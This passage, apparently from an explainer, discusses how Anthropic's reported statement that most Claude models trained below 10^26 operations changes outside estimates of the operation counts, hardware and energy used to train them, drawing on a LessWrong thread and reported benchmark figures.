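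The illustrative run is therefore an upper limit for most of those models, each of which would have used less than 56 GWh if trained on Ironwood at the fleet rate. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that lowering the regulatory threshold to 10^25 operations could bring more Claude models under regulation. This implies that some of them used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which corresponds to about 6 to 56 GWh at the same rate. Anthropic uses several kinds of chips, so these figures are illustrations and not estimates for any particular Claude model.

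How much existing energy estimates change depends on how the estimator got the operation count. Someone who calculated it from a guess at the model's size and training data, then multiplied by energy per operation, has overestimated energy by the same factor as operations. If they estimated 3 × 10^26 operations and the true number was 10^26, their energy figure is three times too high.

An estimate based on the number of chips and the length of the run may have a smaller energy error, or none. This method calculates operations by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed speed. If that speed was too high, the operation count was too high, but multiplying chip-hours by watts could still give the right energy.

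In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's count includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of leading models, revised his figures for Anthropic's Opus 4 series. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit numbers on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. To fit the new limit, he now assumes 16-bit numbers, lower utilisation and a smaller model, which together require about 25,000 H100s. His operation count fell to a third or less, but his hardware estimate only halved. The energy estimate would also halve if the length of the run and the power per chip stayed the same.

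Kaplan's data also weaken the common assumption that a more capable model must have taken more energy to train. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Attributing each improvement to a larger first stage would add energy that nobody used. The later models did need further reinforcement learning, but the energy it used cannot be estimated from these scores.

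These corrections apply only to most of Anthropic's models in one year. Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could exceed 10^26 without contradicting the statement. McCandlish said that the company has no access to other developers' training data and believes its own training is more efficient. Dividing an estimate for Grok or GPT by three because Claude's was too high would therefore still produce a guess.
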